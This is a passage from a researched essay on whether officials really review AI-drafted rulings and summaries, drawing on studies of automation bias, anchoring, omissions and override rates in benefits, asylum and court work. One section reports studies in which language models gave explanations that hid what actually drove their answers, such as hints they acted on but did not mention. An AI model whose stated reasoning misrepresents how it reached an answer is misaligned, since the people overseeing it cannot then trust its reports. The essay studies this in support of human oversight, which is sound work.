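The other experiment is closer to reviewing a risk score. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a table of facts whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, such as "fail". One group got no explanation, and the others read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The predictions were right about 70 percent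 of the time.

People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Their decisions did not become more accurate, apparently because they followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is the most direct support for the claim that prose makes errors harder to catch, particularly because participants learned after every choice whether they had been right. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and people took much longer to decide after reading them. Official rulings normally have a neutral tone, so the result for neutral explanations is the relevant one for referees.

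Neither experiment isolates the effect of fluency. The explanations added length, reasons and polish together, and neither experiment compared a smooth explanation with a clumsy one that made the same points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

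The same review describes an experiment in which a wrong category alone made radiologists' ratings much worse. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. It suggested a category on the standard scale for breast scans. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
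|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The doctors who reviewed whole drafts caught about a third of the errors, a rate between those of the moderately and the very experienced radiologists. Reading a mammogram and answering a patient are too different for a close comparison. But the radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions even though those came without any prose, so the low catch rate in the patient-reply simulation is not by itself evidence that fluent writing hid the errors.

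## Does a finished draft discourage a different outcome?

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could reject the AI's suggestion by choosing another category. Officials who reject a risk score may have slightly more to do, such as picking a reason code and typing a sentence of explanation. A referee who rejects a drafted ruling has much more to do.

Suppose a draft denies benefits to a cook who quit over unpaid overtime, on the grounds that he never gave the restaurant a chance to pay him. If the draft has the wrong date for his last shift, the referee can correct it in seconds. If the referee thinks the cook did complain, the referee has to add a finding that he complained, give a reason for believing him rather than his manager, and explain why he then had good cause to leave. The referee also has to remove all the reasoning that supported the denial.

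If the effort of rewriting a draft to reach a different outcome deters reviewers, they will edit drafts often but seldom change the outcome. A manager who saw all the edits might conclude that the review was thorough, even if it had never changed a claimant's result.

### What a little extra work does

The best test of effort used a much smaller task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but planted the errors themselves. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

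People who had to type in a number made fewer changes than the group with less to do. They missed more errors, but they also changed fewer figures that were already right. They handled 68 percent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 percent for the other group, and a fuller analysis found no difference in accuracy.

So a little extra effort seems to discourage bad corrections as well as good ones. That could even help an agency whose tool is usually right, because most of its drafts can only be made worse by changing the outcome. In this invented example, a tool writes 1,000 drafts, and 100 of them propose the wrong outcome.

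| Effort needed to change an outcome | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| A little | 45 | 18 | 73 |
| A lot | 5 | 0 | 95 |

A little effort improves the review, but a lot makes it almost useless. The experiment provides evidence about the step from the first row to the second. Rewriting a ruling can take hours, so it may belong in the third row.

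Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence and only the top tenth could win it. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This fits the evidence from Los Angeles that agreement with a machine depends largely on the person.

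### A tool that can write both rulings

Reversing a draft may become easier, because a language model that has drafted a denial can also draft an approval if the referee asks for one. On DETR's 2026 estimates, a reversal would then add 15 to 35 minutes, whereas writing by hand could take several hours. In the checking model described earlier, a draft with linked evidence was worth checking only if a correction took less than about 27 minutes, so redrafting with the language model could make checking worthwhile in many cases.

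However, the second draft would be as polished as the first, whether or not the referee was right to ask for it. If the model argues for whichever side it is told to support, a mistaken referee gets no warning. Making reversals easier could therefore increase mistaken overrides as well as good ones, as the small experiment on emissions figures suggests.

An easy alternative also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Judges in Harris County hardly ever signed the defence's draft, although they had other reasons to side with prosecutors. If referees with a redraft button still almost never reversed a draft, the effort of rewriting would be a poor explanation for how rarely they did so.

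Officials could also choose the outcome before the tool writes anything, as Rodriguez sometimes does. Either outcome would then take the same amount of work. The agency would lose some of the time it hoped to save, because the official would have to study the case first, but officials should do that before signing a ruling anyway.

### The Colorado trial

The trial closest to everyday benefits work used a tool that drafts on request. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with the US Department of Labor and the Colorado agency that runs the state's unemployment insurance. Colorado's adjudicators make the first decision on a claim. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, or leave something out, the adjudicator sends them questions, a process that can take weeks.

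The tool helped the adjudicator write the questions. It suggested topics based on the claim, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picked from these topics and could type further instructions. A second model then drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

Eight adjudicators tried the tool on a sample of 200 historical claims from people who had quit their jobs. They handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two of whom had the tool. The trial produced 788 questionnaires, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted and left some claims unfinished.

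Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. They also saw questionnaires that the tool had written alone and some that the agency had sent when it first handled the claims.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference |
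| Adjudicator with tool, or tool alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool, clearly |
| Tool alone, or the original | 90 | Tool 54%, original 31% |
| Adjudicator alone, or the original | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% |

The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster, but on complex ones they spent the saved time editing. Questionnaires written with the tool averaged 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. Even so, all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly.

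Adjudicators sent the draft unedited 22 percent of the time and discarded it to write something new only 1 percent of the time. Usually they edited it, and the second row of the table shows that their edits improved it. Magesh and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of either automation bias or under-reliance.

That is a fair reading for this task, since the adjudicators improved on the drafts rather than merely approving them. But we can't tell how many errors they missed, because the researchers did not plant any.

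The adjudicators had already chosen the topics, so the tool was carrying out their plan. This explains the 1 percent figure better than a tendency to stick with a finished draft. Effort can't be the main reason, because a new questionnaire needs only about four questions. A referee in Nevada, however, receives a ruling without having told the tool what to conclude.

A list of questions also has no outcome to reverse, so the nearest equivalent in the trial was the choice of whether to send any questions. Adjudicators followed up on 87 percent of claims both with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring, because a tool that always has topics to suggest might tempt people to ask about claims that are already clear. However, the tool did not recommend for or against following up.

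Conditions were also unusually good. The adjudicators were not under pressure from a backlog, and the software put the relevant information in one place. They were relatively experienced, and managers had helped choose them. Even without the tool, their questionnaires were much better than the originals, so they were either better than the average adjudicator or taking more care than usual. Under a heavy caseload, the share of unedited drafts could be well above 22 percent.

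The tool may matter most to weaker staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Their work had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but was just as good with it. This benefits claimants, who should not get a worse investigation because of who opens their file. But people who rely on a tool to notice a topic may be less likely to notice when it leaves one out.

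### Drafts that clinicians ignore

Medical staff discard drafts far more often than Colorado's adjudicators did. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used an average of 20 percent of the AI drafts available to them, almost the same share as at the New York health system mentioned earlier. Primary care nurses averaged 11 percent and clinical pharmacists 44 percent, and individuals varied widely within each group.

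Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots, use was low and drafts almost always needed editing before being sent.

These figures show that professionals usually don't use the drafted reply on their screen, even though it is often decent. This counts against the claim that they simply accept whatever a machine drafts.

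But a clinician loses very little by ignoring a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives median times for replies that clinicians wrote in different ways. (Because these are medians, the first two columns don't add up to the third.)

| How the clinician replied | Reading before acting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
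| Started with the draft, kept less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Started with the draft, kept more | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

Discarding most of the draft took 18 seconds longer than using it, and the study found no significant difference in total time. If people keep drafts to avoid the effort of replacing them, we should expect clinicians to reject these freely. Clinicians' low use of drafted replies to patients is therefore compatible with referees hardly ever rejecting a draft that would take two hours to replace.

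Clinicians who started with a draft also spent about 20 seconds longer reading before they began to write. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which primary care doctors with access to drafts likewise spent more time reading. They spent no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

The doctors now had two texts to read, the patient's message and the draft, and they may have spent all the extra seconds on the draft. The longer reading time therefore doesn't show that they reviewed more carefully. Researchers would have to time the two texts separately to learn whether a draft makes people read the source less closely.

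The examples from Tai-Seale and colleagues' study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, are more encouraging. Doctors kept the pleasantries and edited the substance, the opposite of what critics of AI drafts fear. Some doctors complained that the drafts recommended appointments too readily. Advice on what the patient should do next is the closest thing to an outcome in a medical reply, so these doctors had noticed a slant in the part that mattered most. The study does not establish how often they changed that advice.

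We also can't infer much from low use about whether people catch errors in the drafts they do use. Many of the doctors in the simulation with planted errors sent faulty drafts unedited. A clinician could ignore four drafts out of five because they sound wrong or aren't worth the trouble, and still miss a dangerous mistake in the fifth.

### When the draft changes the reader's mind

A reviewer who disagrees with a draft may sign it anyway because changing it takes effort, but anchoring may keep the reviewer from disagreeing in the first place. The best evidence on anchoring comes from writing assistants whose suggestions favor one side of an issue.

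Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

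People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the position its suggestions supported. Their own opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those given suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. The assistant had the largest effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also clearly affected those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences. Only 10 percent of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it probably agreed with their own view, compared with 30 percent when it disagreed. A referee may likewise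 be least likely to notice a slant in a draft that favors their own view.

Later work found a larger shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments published in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those with a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent this shift.

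People's views shifted even when they accepted none of the suggestions. Counting edits can therefore be a misleading way to judge review, because a referee could rewrite every sentence of a draft and still take the conclusion from it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They then reworded those ideas and added their own experiences, which may have made the ideas feel like their own. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its explanation is similar to Dominguez Braswell's worry about the small choices already made in a draft before a judge reads it.

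#### From writing an essay to reviewing a ruling

A referee reads a finished draft, whereas these participants were writing their own text. The difference seems to matter, because the suggestions in the 2026 research shifted people's views more than reading the same arguments in a fixed list did, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The half-point shift is therefore probably too high an estimate for someone who only reads.

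Other evidence suggests that finished text still has some influence on people's views. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research by Dhillon and colleagues in which assistants influenced opinions more when they suggested whole paragraphs. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who read an AI summary reported views closer to its position on four public issues than people who saw no summary. But readers may also learn something from a summary, and changing their minds for that reason is not a fault. A better comparison would give everyone the same facts and vary only the conclusion.

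Opinions about social media also differ from findings in a benefits case because no document can settle whether social media is good for society, whereas a payslip may show whether an employer paid overtime. Anchoring should be weaker where the evidence is clear and the referee looks at it. It could be strong in a case that depends on which of two witnesses to believe, because little in the file would give the referee reason to depart from the draft.

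Researchers could measure a draft's effect on rulings by copying the design of Jakesch and colleagues. Suppose 100 referees receive the same case file, 50 with a draft that grants benefits and 50 with an equally good draft that denies them. If the drafts have no influence, roughly the same share of each group will grant benefits. If 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second do so, the ruling depended on the draft for about 40 referees in every 100. The test works even if nobody knows the right answer, which is useful in close cases. Giving half of each group a button that redrafts the ruling for the other side would help show how much of the gap comes from the effort of rewriting and how much from anchoring.

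Forming a view before reading the draft may offer some protection. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the assistant experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they usually kept their own answer, but they changed it about 33 percent of the time, which is still a lot given that the AI was biased. Judging faces is also very different from deciding a claim.

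### How often do officials reverse a drafted outcome?

There seem to be no published figures on how often judges or arbitrators reverse an outcome that an AI has drafted. The systems that could supply them are new, or handle cases where reversals would be rare anyway.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. This is almost exactly the task in question. But the tool began with two-party construction disputes argued entirely on paper, and its first award had not been issued by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

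Judges in Kazakhstan already review and sign automated draft rulings. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan's AI integration in criminal justice* reports that they use these drafts for routine, uncontested matters such as recovering child support. If nobody disputes the result, a near-zero reversal rate would be normal and would be weak evidence of how closely the judges had read the drafts.

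The JudgeGPT trial did not measure how often judges who asked the tool for a decision then decided the other way. The closest figure for complete decisions is the 3 percent from Harris County, but it is a poor predictor for an AI tool because prosecutors wrote those drafts.

The evidence that professionals edit AI drafts is much stronger than the evidence on whether they change the outcome. They often edit drafts when they have time and a reason to, and in Colorado their edits improved the drafts. When replying to patients, they also ignore drafts that are easy to replace. None of these studies shows an official deciding that the wrong side had won and rewriting the ruling, so the claim that finished drafts discourage reversals is plausible but largely untested.

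Nevada could probably produce the first useful figure, an override rate for complete drafted rulings. DETR investigates when a referee disagrees with its tool, so it should have a record of those cases to count. The investigations might also show how many of the referees were right.

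## Which reasoning errors can a reader find?

A referee who is willing to reverse a draft still has to notice its mistakes. They can find some with a single search, but others don't show in the text.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates the mistakes in AI-written legal documents into errors of commission, which are false statements such as invented citations, and errors of omission, which are missing facts, arguments or rules that should be in the text. Williams works for a New York appeals court and studied the state's rules on legal AI, which rely heavily on careful human review. He expects a reviewer to spot an invented citation but to struggle with an omission.

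This division doesn't cover a draft whose reasons are true and complete but did not influence how the model reached its answer. The table includes that problem and sorts the others by what a reader needs in order to find them.

| Error | Invented example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The draft relies on a court case that does not exist | A legal database |
| Misstated fact | The draft puts a resignation in May instead of March | The right page of the record |
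| Wrong rule | The draft applies a real statute that does not cover part-time staff to a part-time worker | Knowledge of the law, or time to research it |
| Missing fact or argument | The draft skips a witness | The whole record, or a good memory of the hearing |
| Reasons that did not produce the outcome | The model would have decided differently if the claimant had another name | Many cases, or an experiment |

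The errors near the top are easier to find, but they aren't always the most harmful. An invented citation may change nothing if a real case supports the same rule, whereas overlooking a witness can deprive someone of months of benefits.

### What a reader can look up

A reader can check whether a cited case exists without legal judgment or knowledge of the dispute. This is partly why invented citations are the best-known failure of legal AI. Williams mentions a public database that had logged more than 2,200 incidents of AI hallucination. Opposing lawyers can prove this kind of error in minutes, so it gets reported, but nobody keeps a similar list of witnesses omitted from drafts.

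Someone still has to do the easy checks, as the two withdrawn federal rulings showed. Williams gives another example, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required staff to verify AI output independently.

A misstated fact takes longer to find because the reader has to locate the right page. If the draft gives a page number, this may take a minute. An accurate quotation can still mislead, for instance if the witness took the statement back two lines later, so the reader also has to read the surrounding text.

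A wrong rule can pass both of these checks. Williams cites a New York judge who complained about "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, such as ignoring appeals court decisions that the trial court has to follow. The cited case exists and the quotation may be exact, but a different case controls the answer. A referee who applies the same few statutes every day would probably notice the error, but a new referee might not, and would have little reason to research a rule that comes with a genuine citation.

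### What a draft leaves out

Suppose a hospital cleaner named Dana loses her job for leaving a night shift early, and the state refuses her unemployment benefits. She appeals, and after the hearing a tool drafts these findings:

1. Staff may not leave during a shift without a manager's permission.
2. Dana signed a copy of this rule in January.
3. In March she received a written warning for leaving early.
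4. On 12 May she left at 1:40 a.m., four hours before her shift ended.
5. Her manager, Mr Cole, testified that he did not give her permission to leave.
6. Leaving without permission after a warning is misconduct, and the law denies benefits to people dismissed for misconduct.

The draft then rejects her appeal. Every finding is true. The referee can look up the rule, the signature, the warning, the time on the door log and Cole's answer in the transcript, and all of them match the draft.

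But Cole was on holiday that night. Forty minutes after Cole testified, the deputy who had covered for him told the hearing that Dana had cut her hand and that he had sent her home. She had permission to leave, so there was no misconduct, and she should receive benefits.

The draft never states that Dana left without permission. The reader fills in that step because Cole's testimony comes just before the rule. Links to the evidence wouldn't help much, since each would lead to a passage that supports the finding.

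A referee who ran the hearing might remember the deputy, but might not after hearing 20 other cases. A caseworker with only the file would have to read the transcript to the end to find the deputy. A suspicious reader might ask who was in charge at 1:40 a.m., but nothing in the draft would prompt that question.

Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. He argues that reading the output therefore cannot, "even in principle", satisfy a duty of careful review.

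A reader can sometimes notice that a whole step is missing. An experienced referee knows what a misconduct ruling should contain, so if Dana's draft had not mentioned permission at all, the referee could have seen the gap without opening the file. But a reader can't see that a fact is missing when the step already looks complete, as it does once Cole has testified. The doctors who reviewed AI replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, perhaps because they knew what a good reply should cover and the patient's message was short enough to read in full.

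Redoing the work also uses up the time the draft was meant to save. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox". In practice the agency saves time only if referees accept some risk of omissions, and it can't know how large that risk is without measuring it. Williams found that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to catch the failures. In his own article he argues from the rules and has no data on this either.

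A risk score leaves out even more than a draft does, but nobody would mistake a label such as "likely misconduct" for an account of the hearing. Dana's draft looks like a full account, so the referee may feel that someone has already looked for evidence about permission.

### The Home Office's interview summaries

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. An interview transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The official still chooses the outcome and writes the reasons, but the summaries are useful for studying omissions because they have to leave out most of the interview.

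The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Specialists read every summary before decision-makers saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had missing information. Staff handled those cases in the usual way. Decision-makers who used the remaining summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. That was a 32 percent reduction, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

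A quality check on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups. This is encouraging for the summaries that passed, but it can't show whether officials would have noticed the bad ones, because the specialists had already removed them.

The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence would have had to search the whole transcript to check it. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said this limited the time they saved. Twenty-three percent of pilot users said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

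#### After the rollout

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Specialists stopped reading every summary first and checked a sample instead. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results that the department released under freedom of information law. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22 percent. The other 19 neither passed nor failed and may be ones that the specialists flagged for a second look. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries again, and 30 failed again.

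Between 15 and 22 percent of the sample was unfit for use, depending on which review one trusts, compared with 9 percent in the pilot. This does not prove that the tool got worse, because the specialists may have been stricter the second time. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaigners who published the comparison acknowledged it was unclear exactly how the specialists had tested the summaries.

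The marking scheme, which Illingworth quotes, is more worrying. A summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case, or if they give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't fail it.

Some omissions probably do make a summary fail, because a specialist could call it useless if it left out the main reason someone fled. But a summary like the findings in Dana's appeal, accurate and helpful except for one missing answer, could pass. So the 22 percent may not include the errors that officials are least able to see.

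The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) criticizes the Home Office because specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated from April to July. That figure is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It assumes one summary for each of the roughly 70,000 asylum cases that the department would have handled in four months. If only half of those cases had a summary, the share would be 0.6 percent.

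Checking a small share of summaries is enough to estimate the failure rate. With a random sample of 203, the true rate would probably be within about six percentage points of 22%. But checking so few hardly protects anyone, because more than 99 in every 100 summaries reach officials unchecked. Specialists caught the bad summaries in the pilot, but decision-makers now have to catch them, and nobody has tested whether they can.

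#### The department's defence

Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. He said quality checks test whether officials considered every document submitted in support of a claim. If officials always read everything, a fact missing from a summary should do little harm.

Illingworth finds this hard to reconcile with the 23 minutes. The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so he thinks the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. But it can also help officials read the transcript faster, because they already know what it is about, and some officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Still, someone who skims a transcript with the summary in mind will probably slow down at the passages it mentions. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a lawyer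 warned in a March 2026 opinion of "a significant risk" that officials who rely on summaries instead of reviewing all the evidence will overlook something relevant.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission, and can correct the record of the interview but never sees the summary. Illingworth quotes an August 2026 letter from Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirming that the department does not specifically tell claimants about its use of AI. The appeals court in Riverside sends its tentative opinions to both sides, so they can point out what is missing. The Home Office could likewise send claimants a one-page summary at little cost, although some would need a translation.

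The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. Ministers have so far declined an audit because they consider the tool to be at an early stage, according to Illingworth. The department has also been moving closer to drafted decisions. In December 2025 it was working on an "asylum letter writing assistant", according to an earlier written answer (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). If the assistant writes decision letters, the reasons given for decisions could also contain omissions.

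### A checklist with quotations

The best evidence for the optimists comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the court can rule for the company without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Only 6 percent of people sued in these cases respond, so usually nobody points out what is missing from the company's papers. Court attorneys have to find the gaps themselves, in files that average 55 pages, and they have about four minutes for each case.

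*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Law students checked each case against a detailed list of legal requirements. They found that 4 percent had major defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late or missing evidence. In another 10 percent the court should have awarded less money, and 32 percent needed corrected papers before judgment.

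These reviewers had no AI draft to mislead them, but they still failed to notice that documents were missing. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the audit covered. Comparisons between an AI tool and careful human reading should account for the fact that some offices don't have time to read carefully.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. It breaks seven legal requirements into smaller questions and answers each question separately, but it does not write a ruling. For each question, the software retrieves the most relevant pages, and a language model picks out quotations or tables that bear on the answer. The software searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation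 and links to the highlighted passages.

This removes most invented quotations before anyone reads them. It also makes some omissions visible. A written ruling might never mention that the file lacks a sworn declaration, but the assistant has to fill in a line for the declaration.

#### How people did with it

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant. Everyone had the case files, the list of requirements and up to ten minutes per case.

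On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0 percent, and cut the time for each requirement by 25.9 percent. The gains varied a lot between requirements. (The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.)

| Requirement | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Fewer errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
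| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

We can also use the study's accuracy figures to count the two kinds of mistake. Each group made 1,428 decisions about requirements, and the case had a real defect in 89 of them.

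| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | about 145 | about 77 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant often rejected a requirement even though the file contained evidence for it. Showing students where to find that evidence is very useful, but it only helps them find what is in the file.

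The students with the assistant also did better at the harder task, catching defects. However, six of the eight extra defects they caught came from one simple check of whether the company had asked for more than it claimed in its original complaint. Both groups missed three of the six defects in the chain of ownership, which a reader has to check by piecing together each sale of the debt. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a tool helps least when the reader has to combine several documents.

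#### What people did when it was wrong

Worledge and colleagues report that users caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But students without the assistant judged slightly more of the items it got wrong correctly, so some users followed bad advice on items they would otherwise have got right.

The published accuracy figures imply that about 106 recommendations were wrong and that about 91 decisions were wrong after review. Review therefore corrected about 15 more answers than it made wrong. If users corrected more than half of the wrong recommendations (at least 54), they must also have overturned at least 39 correct ones. That is about 3 percent of the correct recommendations, and the share could be as high as 7 percent.

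The caseworkers who answered food stamp questions with a chatbot did much worse than the law students on both counts. They had to rely on memory, while the law students had a quotation and the file it came from. The tasks differed too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that being able to check an answer matters a lot.

The errors that users caught may have been the easier ones to catch. At least 13 of the wrong recommendations were false alarms, because they concerned the two requirements that every case met. After a false alarm, the user knows what to look for and can find it. A mistaken "Satisfied" with a genuine quotation is harder to catch, and the overall result combines both kinds of error.

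The students also had more time than the court's attorneys, who might check fewer links in four minutes. People who use the assistant for months may come to trust it too much or too little. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court, which should help answer both questions.

Unemployment appeals would be a harder test than debt-buyer cases. California law lists what a debt buyer has to show, and most of it is in documents. In an unemployment appeal, a referee has to weigh testimony, and no list can name every fact that might matter. A checklist for Dana's appeal would surely include "Did a manager give permission?", and a good search might find the deputy's answer. But if the software retrieved only the passage from Cole, the checklist would show "no" beside an accurate quotation.

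Even so, an agency could reduce hidden omissions by having a tool answer each legal question separately, with the evidence on both sides, before it writes any prose. The referee would then at least know which questions the tool had addressed.

### When the stated reasons did not produce the outcome

Even if Dana's draft had included the deputy and reached the right result, its reasons might not describe how the model got there. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely to fit what came before. Training rewards explanations that people find convincing, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer.

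Worledge and colleagues used quotations partly for this reason, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations contained reasons for A based on the content of the question, with no mention of the pattern.

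Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Later models may do better or worse, but a reader could not tell from one piece of reasoning.

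For many rulings, how the model reached the outcome matters less than it seems to. If the facts in a draft are true and complete, the rule is the right one, and the outcome follows from them, the claimant gets the decision that the law requires. It makes no difference to Dana whether the model weighed the deputy's testimony or imitated an old ruling about a cut hand. Similarly, an appeals court asks whether a judge's written reasons support the result, and doesn't try to find out what the judge was thinking.

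This defence depends on the reasons being strong enough to settle the case, and in close cases they often aren't. If two plausible witnesses contradict each other, a model can write a sound ruling for either side. Something that appears nowhere in the text, such as the claimant's name or the length of the employer's submission, may decide which one it writes. Rodriguez suspected something similar when an AI tool chose the legal test favoured by the side that had filed more briefs.

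As with the biased hiring recommendations, a referee who reads one draft at a time could never find this kind of unfairness.

An experiment can test whether a defendant's name affects the assistant's accuracy. Worledge and colleagues took 155 debt cases and replaced the defendant's name throughout the files with names that Americans tend to associate with different races and genders. They ran the assistant on eight versions of each case. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The researchers think that factual questions with quoted evidence leave little room for bias, but that addresses or spending patterns might still cause it.

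A disputed hearing leaves more room for names to affect the outcome, because the model has to judge who is believable. An agency could run the same test on old appeals by changing only the names and checking whether any outcomes change. The agency would not need to trust or read the model's explanations.

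## How to tell whether drafts are being reviewed

Changing the names in old appeals tests the tool, but an agency also has to test the people who sign the drafts. Many agencies would start with the override rate, because they measure it for risk scores.

An override rate is less informative when the tool drafts text than when it produces a risk score. An official who treats a case as low risk after the tool rated it "high" has clearly disagreed with the tool. A reviewer of a draft can fix a date, add a witness, replace a weak reason with a better one, or grant benefits from May instead of March. Counting only reversals would miss most of what a good reviewer does, but counting every edit would give a corrected comma the same weight as a reversal.

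Agreeing with a draft also leaves less evidence of review than agreeing with a score. An official who agrees with a score still writes a decision, and a supervisor can read it to see whether the official understood the case. A referee who agrees with a draft adds only a signature, and a supervisor can't tell from it whether the referee read the draft.

Override counts miss some disagreement. If a referee tells the tool which side should win before it writes the draft, the draft matches the final ruling and there is no override to count. The Polish caseworkers who changed their answers to get the profile they wanted also disagreed without recording an override.

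### Six possible measures

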